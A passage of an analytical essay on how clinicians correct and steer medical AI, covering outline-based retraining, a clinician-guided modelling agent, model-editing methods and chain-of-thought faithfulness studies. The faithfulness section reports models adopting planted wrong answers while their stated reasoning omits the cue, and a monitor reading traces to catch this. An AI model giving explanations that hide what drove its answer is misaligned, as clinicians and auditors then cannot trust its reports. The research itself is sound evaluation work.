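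*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for making such corrections in a network that has already been trained. The method needs only a small set of images with labelled findings. Roughly, software shifts the network's internal values as little as possible until a probe's output matches the finding the doctor entered, and the rest of the network then recalculates its answer.

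Laguna and colleagues also define a measure of how much corrections improve a network's answers, and use it to train networks further so that they benefit more from corrections. On chest X-rays, these networks gained more from them than concept bottleneck models did. A developer who wants corrections but doesn't need the whole calculation to pass through named findings therefore has less reason to build a bottleneck from the start.

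A model that links images and text can label the findings instead of people. That saves doctors' time, but a mistake by the labelling model could give a finding the wrong meaning. The doctor would also be less sure than with a bottleneck that the finding she corrects affects the answer the way she expects, because the rest of the network's internal values still affect it too.

### Marking where the network should look

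Retraining from marked regions is a form of model editing because it makes a lasting change to the model. A doctor who sees that a heat map highlights the wrong area of an X-ray draws an outline around the right one. Software then trains the network further, with an added penalty for relying on anything outside the outline.

Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MEDebiaser*, describe a program that lets physicians do this without writing code. It uses Grad-CAM for the heat maps. The training minimises a loss with two parts, which in symbols comes to:

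L = L_diagnosis + w × (1/P) Σₚ (Hₚ − Mₚ)²

L_diagnosis penalises wrong diagnoses. P is the number of pixels, Hₚ is the brightness of the heat map at pixel p on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mₚ is 1 inside the doctor's outline and 0 outside. The weight w sets how much the heat map counts compared with the diagnosis, and the program adjusts it according to how common each condition is in the data.

Here is the second part for an invented image with only four areas, in which the doctor has outlined the lining of the lung:

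| Area | Doctor's outline | Heat map before | Squared difference | Heat map after | Squared difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Side marker | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Lung lining | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Heart | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Shoulder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.365 | | 0.023 |

The penalty falls when the heat map fades over the side marker or brightens over the lung lining. It is smallest when the heat map fills the whole outline evenly, even if a doctor drew a large outline around a small abnormality.

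An outline gives the network much less guidance than a redrawn curve gives a GAM. A physician who outlines the lung lining cannot know which weights the training will alter or how that will affect other diagnoses, whereas the physician who flattened the temperature curve knew exactly which children's scores would change.

### The MEDebiaser experiments

Shi and colleagues use "bias" narrowly, to mean the errors a network makes because some conditions are rare in its training data and because it confuses others that often appear together there. They do not mean worse results for women or older patients.

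Their main experiment used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Software had extracted the labels, which cover 14 conditions, from radiologists' reports. The researchers split about a tenth of the collection into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Physicians then chose 100 X-rays, focusing on pleural thickening (thickening of the lining around the lung), which is rare in the data and which the network often got wrong. They outlined the relevant regions on each X-ray.

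The researchers retrained the network on these 100 images, once with the outlines and once with only the diagnoses. This comparison separates the effect of the outlines from the effect of additional training on the same images.

| | Before | Retrained on diagnoses only | Retrained with outlines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.675 |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 12.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
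| Share of cases found | 30.6% | 32.0% | 37.5% |

The outlines seem to have helped, but the model still missed more than 60% of cases, and five out of six of its positive results were wrong.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The first 50 outlined images raised the AUC by only 0.007, to 0.620, while the next 50 raised it by 0.055, which is an odd jump. With 100 images chosen at random instead of for pleural thickening, the AUC was 0.631. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because the test set had only about 1,100 X-rays, few of which would show a rare condition, and Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

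In a second study, six ear, nose and throat doctors, each paired with an engineer, used the program on images from inside the ear. The dataset had 3,084 images with seven labels. Each doctor worked on a label whose published examples show a foreign object and a strand of hair. They drew between 18 and 49 outlines over three to five rounds of retraining, which took them between 6 and 19 minutes, not counting computing time. That is a little over 20 seconds per outline, and less work than labelling a whole dataset, but one doctor did not want to spend much time on it, and another thought it would become exhausting with more images.

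The evidence of success in this study comes mostly from questionnaires. On a scale from 1 to 7, the doctors gave the program an average of 5.67 for reducing the problem of rare labels, and the engineers gave it 4.83. For telling apart conditions that occur together, the averages were 5.17 and 4.5. The doctors had watched the heat maps move towards the right places. Two engineers, who paid more attention to the accuracy figures, said these had hardly changed. One said "the metrics only show small improvements" but expected more outlines to bring larger gains. The disagreement fits a simpler explanation, that the heat maps improved more than the diagnoses did.

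### Tests on the images used for correction

A corrected model has to be tested on patients who played no part in the correction. It is unclear whether the pleural thickening experiment met this condition. Before choosing the 100 X-rays, the physicians reviewed heat maps from both the validation set and the test set, and Shi and colleagues do not specify which set the chosen images came from. If some came from the test set, the retrained network was tested partly on images used to retrain it. Both retrained versions used the same 100 images, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the outlines could still have helped the network memorise those cases.

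A study of breast cancer shows how misleading this kind of test can be. In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma*, Han, Eldaly and Oyelere (2025) trained a network to recognise the most common type of breast cancer in small patches of tissue images. They propose that pathologists correct its wrong diagnoses and add the corrected images to the training data. To test this, they added 40 test images that the network had got wrong to the training set, with their true labels, and retrained it. They did this four times with different images. Accuracy on the 40 added images rose from 0% to between 70% and 85%.

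According to the description of the method, these were the same 40 images the network had just trained on, but a diagram caption refers to 40 new ones. If they were the same, the experiment shows that a network can learn examples when it is given the answers. The network still got 37 of the 160 wrong, which is more surprising.

The starting figure of 0% is also an artefact of selection, since the researchers chose images that the network had got wrong. Some were probably borderline cases that the network would have classified correctly after another round of training, even without the corrections. Han and colleagues do not report how the retrained network performed on the thousands of other test images, of which the original had classified 93.65% correctly. Their results would therefore show an improvement even if the network had learned 30 hard cases and forgotten 100 easy ones.

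None of these experiments tested a corrected model at another hospital. Shi and colleagues took all their X-rays from one collection, so their test set would share any shortcut in the training data. Removing shortcuts is supposed to reduce the accuracy loss that Zech and colleagues found at a new hospital, so an external test would be the most direct way to check whether the outlines worked.

### When the heat map improves and the shortcut stays

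After this kind of retraining, a heat map that has moved from the side marker to the lung is weaker evidence than usual that the network has stopped using the marker, because the training directly rewards a better heat map. Training can lower the penalty by changing what the network relies on, or by changing its weights in a way that moves the bright area but leaves the shortcut in place.

A network may still rely on a side marker that its Grad-CAM map doesn't highlight. Each cell of the map's coarse grid combines information from a wide part of the image, so a side marker can influence a cell that the map draws over the lung. The map also leaves out negative evidence, so it may not highlight one hospital's marker if the network uses that marker as a sign that a patient is healthy.

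Other shortcuts lie inside the marked region. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital from most parts of an X-ray, so outlining the lungs would not have removed that shortcut. A chest tube can also run through the area a doctor would mark for a collapsed lung.

Outlines work best when the shortcut and the disease are in different places and the doctor knows where the disease is. A foreign object in the ear meets both conditions. Pleural thickening is harder because it often appears with fluid around the lung, which can lie in the same area. In ChestX-ray14, 849 X-rays have both labels. A network that has learned to report thickening whenever it detects fluid could produce a heat map that closely matches the doctor's outline and still wrongly report thickening in every patient who has only fluid.

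Researchers could check for this by counting how often the network's output includes thickening on X-rays that show fluid alone, before and after the retraining. For a side marker, they could swap the markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and see whether the prediction still changes. Shi and colleagues report neither check. They do recommend that engineers use separate data to test every version a physician has retrained before a hospital uses it, which would at least catch a version that had become less accurate overall.

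## Clinicians steer an AI agent that builds a risk model

HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments) involves doctors while developers are still deciding what goes into a model, whereas doctors who use GAM Changer or MEDebiaser start from a finished one. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which comes mainly from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). An AI agent, a language model that can run statistical software, searches doctors' and nurses' notes for findings that predict an outcome. A team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the resulting model, changes the agent's instructions and runs it again.

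The finished model is a short list of yes-or-no questions about the patient, each with a weight. Notes contain much that tables of results leave out, but there are too many possible questions for any team to test them all by hand. Questions about smoking alone could include whether the patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit.

### One round, step by step

1. The language model reads each patient's notes and lists short phrases that describe the patient, such as "neck pain".
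2. Software finds the phrases most closely associated with the outcome.
3. Using these phrases and its general medical knowledge, the language model writes a first set of questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient experiencing a headache?"
4. The language model answers every question for every patient, and a logistic regression gives each question a weight.
5. The agent takes out one question, looks for phrases that predict what the remaining questions miss, and proposes replacements. It keeps the best one if that raises the AUC on patients set aside for this purpose. It repeats this step ten times, moving through the list.
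6. The team opens a web page that shows the questions and weights, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients with wrong predictions, and the accuracy on held-out patients.
7. Clinicians and data scientists meet to discuss what looks wrong. The data scientists turn their conclusions into new instructions or new code, and the next round begins.

Each review took one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours for a process that often takes months. That total includes only the time people spent reviewing results and giving feedback.

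### A brain bleed among the predictors

The first task was to predict which children would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury after a blow to the head. Doctors need to know this before they order a CT scan, because the radiation can cause cancer but skipping the scan can mean missing an injury. The team was one paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They used the notes of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, from a children's hospital's emergency departments in Oakland and at Mission Bay in San Francisco. They asked the agent for five questions.

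The first model had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its inputs was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn of a bleed only from the CT scan, so the model was using the result of the test it was supposed to help them decide whether to order. The team had already excluded notes written after the scan, but found that half of the patients concerned had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or a scan. In other cases, staff had mentioned scan results in notes that passed the filter. After the team removed the affected patients, 304 cases remained and the same model's AUC fell to 0.88.

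Kamran and colleagues found the same kind of leakage in Epic's sepsis alarm years after its release. Here the team caught it in one review, because the question was written in plain words and they knew when in a child's care a bleed is detected. The agent would not have removed the question by itself, because it chooses questions by AUC and the leak raised the AUC.

| After round | What the team noticed | What the data scientists changed | AUC of the next model |
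|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | One question was about a brain bleed; another asked whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness, whatever the score was | Removed patients with known results; instructed the agent to ask about the patient, not the note | 0.90 |
| 2 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each weight to point in the direction the language model expected | 0.90 |
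| 3 | AUC was 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied a quarter of the patients | Gave the two sites equal weight in training | 0.91 |

Feng and colleagues credit most of these discoveries to the team as a whole, so it is unclear how many the doctor made. The doctor depended on the data scientists to act on them. A clinician can reword the instructions, which are in ordinary English, but reweighting the sites required changing the program.

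I think the change after round 2 is the most doubtful. It would have automatically rejected the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, and with it the evidence of a problem in the data. It would also reject surprising findings that were true.

Steering an agent is less precise than redrawing one curve. The run after the change in the weights' directions replaced four of the five questions, as did the run that gave the two sites equal weight. Only loss of consciousness stayed on the list through all four rounds. The AUC hardly changed, so several quite different lists predict about equally well, and a finding that isn't on the final list may still be important.

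### How well the models predicted

The second task was to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the week after general surgery. The agent read anaesthetists' preoperative notes on 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not. The team, which included one anaesthetist, asked for ten questions and ran three rounds.

The first model did poorly because the agent followed standard instructions to consider only the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then asked for more precise questions, for example defining a fast pulse as more than 100 beats a minute, and the AUC rose to 0.73. The anaesthetist also suspected that medicines taken at home would help predict kidney injury. The agent considered them, but none of the final ten questions is mainly about medicines.

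Feng and colleagues compared HACHI with existing scores, PECARN for brain injury and the Kheterpal index for kidney injury. PECARN is the rule doctors most often use to decide which children need a scan. They also asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, for a list of risk factors and built a model from that list without further review.

| | Brain injury, AUC | Kidney injury, AUC | Kidney injury in later patients, AUC |
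|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing score | 0.75 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| OpenEvidence list | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HACHI before feedback | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI after the last round | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

For brain injury, HACHI had most of its lead over PECARN before anyone gave feedback. People mainly helped by removing a fault that had made the model look better than it was. For kidney injury, feedback took the model from worse than the existing index to better, although much of the gain came from lifting a restriction that people had written into the instructions.

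The comparison is somewhat unfair to PECARN, whose designers wanted it to miss as few injuries as possible and did not fit it to these patients. At a threshold chosen to catch about 90% of injuries, HACHI caught 91% and wrongly flagged 19% of uninjured children, while PECARN caught 94% and wrongly flagged 44%. HACHI would therefore spare many children a scan but miss a few more injuries. The estimates are also imprecise. In the study's preprint, *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), the 95% confidence interval for the share of uninjured children correctly cleared is 55% to 88% for HACHI and 0% to 61% for PECARN.

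The team saw results on held-out patients after each round and changed the procedure in response, so those patients gradually stopped being an independent test. The later kidney patients, who had surgery between April and December 2024, are a more independent test. HACHI still performed best on them, but the more precise questions of round 3 did not improve its score (0.77 before and 0.76 after).

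Neither task included a hospital outside UCSF. After the final round, the brain injury model's AUC at Mission Bay was 0.86, up from 0.71, but that site had supplied training data, so this is not external validation. In the preprint, the same figure was 0.80, which also makes the size of the improvement uncertain. UCSF says tests in real clinical settings are still to come.

### A readable formula with answers from a language model

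The final brain injury model is short enough to print, apart from its baseline:

log odds = baseline + 1.58 × unconsciousness + 0.73 × altered mental status + 0.25 × headache + 0.08 × head trauma − 0.22 × normal gait

Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A child with head trauma who lost consciousness and is now confused scores 2.39 above the baseline. A child with head trauma, a headache and a normal gait scores 0.11 above it. Anyone can check with a calculator that the difference of 2.28 makes the first child's odds of brain injury about ten times as high.

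The formula does not show how the language model arrived at each yes or no. A "no" for normal gait means only that the notes don't mention a normal gait, so a child who staggers gets the same answer as a child whose walking nobody described. Staff's note-taking habits can still affect the prediction, even though the team reworded the questions to prevent this.

A question can also measure something different from what its wording suggests. The team did not expect "head trauma" to be useful, because nearly all of these children had it. When they read the language model's answers, they found that about 5% were "no". In these cases, staff suspected an injury, but nobody had witnessed it and there was no reliable history, as with an abandoned child.

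The answers may not always be yes or no. Feng and colleagues describe them as binary, but the preprint's sample instruction to the language model is to give a probability from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as an example. If the software doesn't round these values, an answer of 0.5 for unconsciousness adds 0.79 and more than doubles the odds. Values between 0 and 1 could also encode information beyond what the question covers, as in a leaky concept bottleneck model.

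The web page lets the team check individual answers, and the agent writes out its reasoning, though a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Feng and colleagues also suggest leaving the language model out at the bedside, where a clinician could answer the five questions herself and follow the whole calculation. But the weights and accuracy figures are based on a language model's reading of notes. A doctor who watches every child walk will record a normal gait more often than the 56% found in the notes. Only a study at the bedside could show whether the model works as well with her answers.

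### What clinicians could do with AICare

AICare gives bedside clinicians more information but no control over the model. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested it with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics at hospitals in China, in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare predicts the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients, and of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. The screen shows how the predicted risk has changed from visit to visit and which measurements contributed most, along with a language model's summary and a comparison with other patients.

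Users could point at a visit to see its values, search the list of measurements, and click on one to see its history. This let them question a prediction, but they could not correct an intermediate value or edit the model. They also could not enter a different blood result to see how the risk would change, though Zhu and colleagues plan to add this feature. Clinicians had more influence during the six years of development. They rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the disease had progressed, and the developers switched to a model that follows patients over time.

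In the experiment, each clinician judged five patients with AICare and five from a plain display of the same records. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if AICare had no effect.

| | Plain record | AICare | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements (8 clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.02 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.02 |
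| Seconds per patient (12 clinicians) | 113 | 118 | 0.77 |

The accuracy figures amount to a rise from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40. Senior clinicians went from 14 to 20 out of 25, while juniors fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. Zhu and colleagues warn that junior clinicians may rely on such systems too much. This is plausible, but the result hardly supports it. They define juniors as people with up to five years' experience, and only one of the eight clinicians fits. The other two in the junior group appear to be nurses with more than ten years' experience.

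AICare made the work feel easier and made users more confident, but there was no clear evidence that it improved their judgments. The plain display had neither predictions nor graphs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions and graphs. Users rated their trust in AICare at 5.18 out of 7 on average, but they had no other AI system to compare it with.

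The explanations did help some users notice errors. One chief physician saw that the written summary flagged "digestive system disease" although the patient's recorded value for it was zero. Another distrusted the importance the model gave to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function.

### The clinician who was not in the room

A doctor who uses HACHI's brain injury model benefits from decisions other clinicians made while it was being built. She probably would not have noticed the leaked scan results by looking at one child's score, and removing them helps every child the model assesses. Unlike AICare's users, she can also read her model's whole formula.

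Suppose a clinician is examining a nine-month-old baby, who can't report a headache or walk normally. The formula scores the baby's risk 0.25 lower than if there were a headache and 0.22 higher than if the gait were normal, though neither answer is evidence about the injury. Because the formula is readable, she can spot this and disregard the score. But she can't change the questions for the next baby, and she might not know that the team excluded children who arrived with scan results from elsewhere.

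Steering during development therefore works as quality control but doesn't give the bedside clinician control over the model. It also depends heavily on who takes part. Each team had one practising doctor, both teams came from the same institution, and the preprint acknowledges that another team might have arrived at different questions. Publishing each round's objections and changes, as Feng and colleagues do, at least lets later users see what the team considered.

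A hospital could go further by collecting objections from its wards and running another round. The software is free, and the instructions the doctor would want to change are in plain English. But the hospital would still need data scientists to make the changes, and the procedure Feng and colleagues describe ends once the original team is satisfied.

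## Whether medical language models give their real reasons and keep corrections

If a doctor asks a general-purpose language model why it suggests a diagnosis, it writes a fluent explanation that may leave out whatever decided the answer. If she tells it that the diagnosis is wrong, it usually gives a new answer, but the correction may be gone when the next conversation starts.

### Planting a cue to test the stated reasons

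Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by planting a cue:

1. They give the model a medical question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with an added sentence that favours a particular wrong answer.
3. They check whether the model switches to that answer.
4. If it does, they check whether its reasoning mentions the added sentence.

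A model that switches its answer without mentioning the cue has left out what changed its answer. A model that does mention the cue may not have relied on it, because it may have used the cue only to check an answer it had already reached. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore uses a second model to judge whether the cue meaningfully influenced the answer.

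*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

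Hospital records contain cues similar to an artificial hint that names the answer, such as a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from one note to the next. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions. One was invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other simply asserted that answer. The study tested a small open model (R1-14B), a large open model (OSS-120B) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The figures for how often the models failed to mention the cue come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

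| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose the wrong answer after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong answer in only 2% of the responses that did not mention the invented evidence, but in 61% of those that did not mention the assertion. Because 87% of its responses to an assertion did not mention it, GPT-5.4 gave the asserted answer without mentioning the assertion in about half of all such responses.

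The two open models also produce a longer reasoning trace before the visible response, and 81% to 98% of these traces mentioned the cue. A second model that read OSS-120B's traces caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. The best result from reading visible responses was 32%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data. Companies that sell the leading models withhold the full trace, so a hospital that uses them gets only the visible response, which is less informative.

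### Changing the question or removing a step

Researchers can also change a clinical detail and see whether the model's reasoning reflects the change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of changes to severity, negation, age or sex altered neither the reasoning nor the answer.

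That figure overstates the problem, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A doctor might also leave out a patient's age if it made no difference. The mountain sickness example is more damaging because the reasoning described a condition that was no longer in the question. Xu, Gao and colleagues also found that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that these mostly small models did not depend on it.

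Afolabi and colleagues removed one reasoning step at a time, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. However, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one whose content also appears elsewhere. If two steps both mention a positive blood culture, removing either one may not change the answer, even though the answer depended on the culture result.

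*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each piece of information affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implies it matters. On 30 exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where 0 means no relationship, and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it provides no evidence that more capable models give more faithful explanations.

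### What an unfaithful account is still good for

An explanation that omits what influenced a model's answer can still serve as a second opinion, as GPT-4's advice could for the radiologists. Suppose a colleague's note guesses that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung. A model repeats the guess and cites a swollen calf, low oxygen and recent surgery as its reasons. If the doctor confirms all three and judges that together they justify a scan, she should order one.

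But she can check only what the account includes. If it leaves out the fever and cough that point to pneumonia, every sentence may be true and the argument still misleading. She may also count the same opinion twice, because the model never mentioned the colleague's note and its answer therefore looks like independent confirmation of the colleague's guess. And the account won't help her predict what the model will do with the next patient.

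An unfaithful explanation is therefore most useful to a clinician who treats it as a list of claims to check. It is less useful to lay people, who often can't check those claims, and to someone auditing the model.

### Four ways to correct a drug recommendation

Suppose a new trial shows that drug B works better than drug A for a certain cancer, but a hospital's language model still recommends A. Someone could correct the model in four ways.

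| Correction | What changes | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| In a conversation | The text that the model rereads before each reply | People in that conversation |
| New instruction or source document | Text that software adds to other conversations | Everyone who uses that system |
| Further training | Many weights, adjusted to fit new examples | Everyone who uses the retrained copy |
| Direct edit | A few weights, recalculated for this fact | Everyone who uses the edited copy |

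Only further training and direct edits count as model editing, because the other two leave the weights alone.

If the doctor types that a new trial favours B, the model will probably switch, but a colleague who opens a new conversation the next morning gets A again. The switch is also only weak evidence that the model has weighed the trial. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, the models followed correct hints almost every time but also followed most of the wrong ones. GPT-5.4 was much more selective about the source of a claim. A false assertion raised its choice of the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when attributed to a patient. The model cannot verify the attribution, so a mistaken correction from someone who sounds senior may change its answer as readily as a sound one.

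The hospital could instead add the trial to a library that software searches before the model answers. The correction then depends on the search finding the trial. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard keyword search placed the right document among its first three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers gave the models the correct evidence directly, scores rose by 20 to 50 percentage points on every type of question. A standing instruction that includes the new finding should therefore be more reliable than a document in the library, at least for a small number of changes.

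To train the model further, engineers show it examples in which B is the right choice and adjust its weights until it chooses B. A direct edit is meant to change the same fact with less disturbance to the rest of the model.

### How a direct edit works

ROME (rank-one model editing), one of the best-known methods, goes roughly like this:

1. Software scrambles the words that name the subject, then restores the model's internal values one layer at a time. The layer that brings back the old answer is a good place to edit.
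2. It records the numbers that enter this layer when the model reads about the subject. These are called the key, k.
3. It searches for an output from the layer that would make the rest of the model answer "B".
4. It changes the layer's weights as little as possible so that k produces this output, with a constraint that protects the outputs for other text.

A much smaller invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the layer has two weights, w = (−2, 1), and multiplies them by the two numbers in the key to get a score. A positive score favours B and a negative one favours A. The key for the trial's question is (1, 0), so the score is −2. To raise it to 2 with the smallest change, the software calculates:

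new w = w + (2 − w·k) × k / (k·k) = (−2, 1) + 4 × (1, 0) = (2, 1)

| Question | Key | Score before | Score after | Right answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Is A or B better for this cancer? | (1, 0) | −2.0 | 2.0 | B |
| The same question, reworded | (0.9, 0.3) | −1.5 | 2.1 | B |
| What should this patient receive? | (0.1, −0.9) | −1.1 | −0.7 | B |
| Is A or B better for another cancer? | (0.6, 0.2) | −1.0 | 1.4 | A |

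Researchers judge an edit by three measures. The first is whether the model gives the corrected answer to the original question, as it did here. The second is whether the correction extends to rephrased questions and to questions that depend on the edited fact. This edit changed the answer to the reworded question but not the treatment decision, because the model represents the treatment question quite differently. The third, often called locality, is whether the edit leaves other knowledge unchanged. This edit also changed the answer about the other cancer, because that question has a similar key. *MedREK* (2025) describes locality as particularly important in medicine. For models that also read images, *MedMKEB* (2025) tests the second measure by swapping in another image of the same medical subject.

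### What the editing benchmarks found

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited three small open models to correct medical exam questions they had got wrong. They then tested the same fact in new clinical scenarios, along with unrelated questions the models had previously answered correctly. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two exams, with one edit at a time:

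| Method | Edited question | New scenario | Unrelated question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before editing | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Further training (LoRA) | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are later direct-editing methods. The exam questions have four options, so a model would get about 25% right if an edit only made it guess. The model edited with MEMIT did little better than this.

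Repeated edits did more damage. After 50 edits with MEMIT, the same model's score on a mathematics test fell from 77.9% to zero, and it began producing strings of random punctuation. AlphaEdit, which was designed for repeated use, kept the score at 76.5% after 100 edits, but those edits lowered the three models' accuracy on a separate set of medical subjects by 9 to 28 percentage points. Teaching a model both an answer and the reasons for it worked somewhat better than teaching the answer alone.

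*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its training method made 930 medical edits while preserving the models' general abilities. The test had no rephrased questions, so it doesn't show whether the models could use what they had learned.

MedKIT comes closest to the drug example. Thede and colleagues collected 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments from published studies. They used 283 of these, from 2025 onwards, to update five small models in weekly batches. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for three approaches. MEMOIR stores edits in an added memory.

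| Question | Library search | Further training | MEMOIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original comparison | up to +11 | +49 | +60 |
| Reworded | about 0 | +36 | +51 |
| Drugs in reverse order | about 0 | +19 | +14 |
| Comparison in free text | about 0 | about 0 | −1 |
| Treatment recommendation | about 0 | about 0 | −2 |

A doctor could ask such a model whether B is better than A, get the right answer, and still see it recommend A for her patient. None of the 12 methods meaningfully improved recommendations. One new trial doesn't always determine what a patient should receive, so some of the unchanged recommendations may have been correct. But recommendations improved when the model was given the evidence directly, so most of the failure probably comes from how the methods store it.

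The models also lost earlier corrections as researchers added new ones. MEMOIR lost 32 of its 48 points when the researchers retested earlier updates, and further training lost 20 to 30. Direct edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged answers about other cancers, while searching a library left them intact. All five models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might store corrections better. If a hospital needs a changed recommendation to take effect now, the evidence favours putting the new finding in the model's instructions.

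### Learning from clinicians' rewrites

Many hospitals already collect corrections without asking for them. Software drafts a note or discharge summary, and a clinician rewrites it before signing. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model can learn from these rewrites. Several of the researchers work for or interned at Abridge AI, which sells such software.

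They first examined 30,000 real visits for which software had drafted the notes. They estimate that in over 45% of the notes, clinicians made at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may add a blood result that arrived after the draft. Her note is correct, but a model trained on it learns to write down blood results that aren't in its input. The estimate is rough because a language model flagged the notes, 57% of them in all, and one researcher checked only 20 of those, finding 80% correctly flagged.

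The real rewrites are private, so the training experiment used simulated ones. Three small open models drafted summaries for up to 5,821 hospital admissions in a public database. GPT-5.5 then rewrote each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

GPT-5.5 also labelled every edit in three ways, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human experts:

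| Label | Agreement with experts |
|---|---:|
| Changes clinical content, or only wording and format | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Has support in the patient's earlier notes, or does not | 78% (117 of 150, for one model's drafts) |
| Would suit clinicians in general, or reflects personal taste | 52% (13 of 25) |

Separating general edits from personal ones was therefore unreliable. Even the experts were unanimous on only 64% of those cases. A rewrite shows what someone changed but not why, whereas the clinicians who steered HACHI could explain their objections to the data scientists.

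The researchers undid the edits they wanted to exclude and trained the models on what remained. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians had written but made them less accurate. One model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. Removing unsupported edits largely avoided this drop and kept much of the gain in similarity to the clinicians' text. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 admissions. In 80% of cases, they judged the untrained model's summaries better supported than those from the model trained on all the edits. When the researchers removed unsupported edits before training, the trained model's summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained model's in 90% of cases.

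When the researchers removed personal edits as well as unsupported ones, the notes better supported two of the models' summaries, but those summaries matched the clinicians' less closely than when the researchers removed only unsupported edits. Some edits that GPT-5.5 labelled personal probably contained useful corrections.

### Who can check that a correction has held

The doctor who corrected the model can ask about drug B again in a new conversation, but this only tests whether the correction persists for one wording of one question. To learn more, she would need to reword the question, reverse the order of the drugs, describe patients who should now receive B, and ask about cancers for which A is still better. Asking the model whether it now prefers B can't replace these tests, because a model can state a fact correctly and still fail to apply it.

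A hospital is better placed than a single doctor to do this testing. Without access to the model's weights, it can have clinicians write such questions with agreed answers, keep the questions out of any training data, and rerun them after every later correction or software update. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital also needs the vendor to announce updates, or a correction could disappear between two tests without anyone on the ward knowing. When a test fails, the hospital can rewrite its own instructions to the model, but only someone with access to the weights can repair the model itself.

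## What the law lets patients and clinicians ask for, and who may change a model

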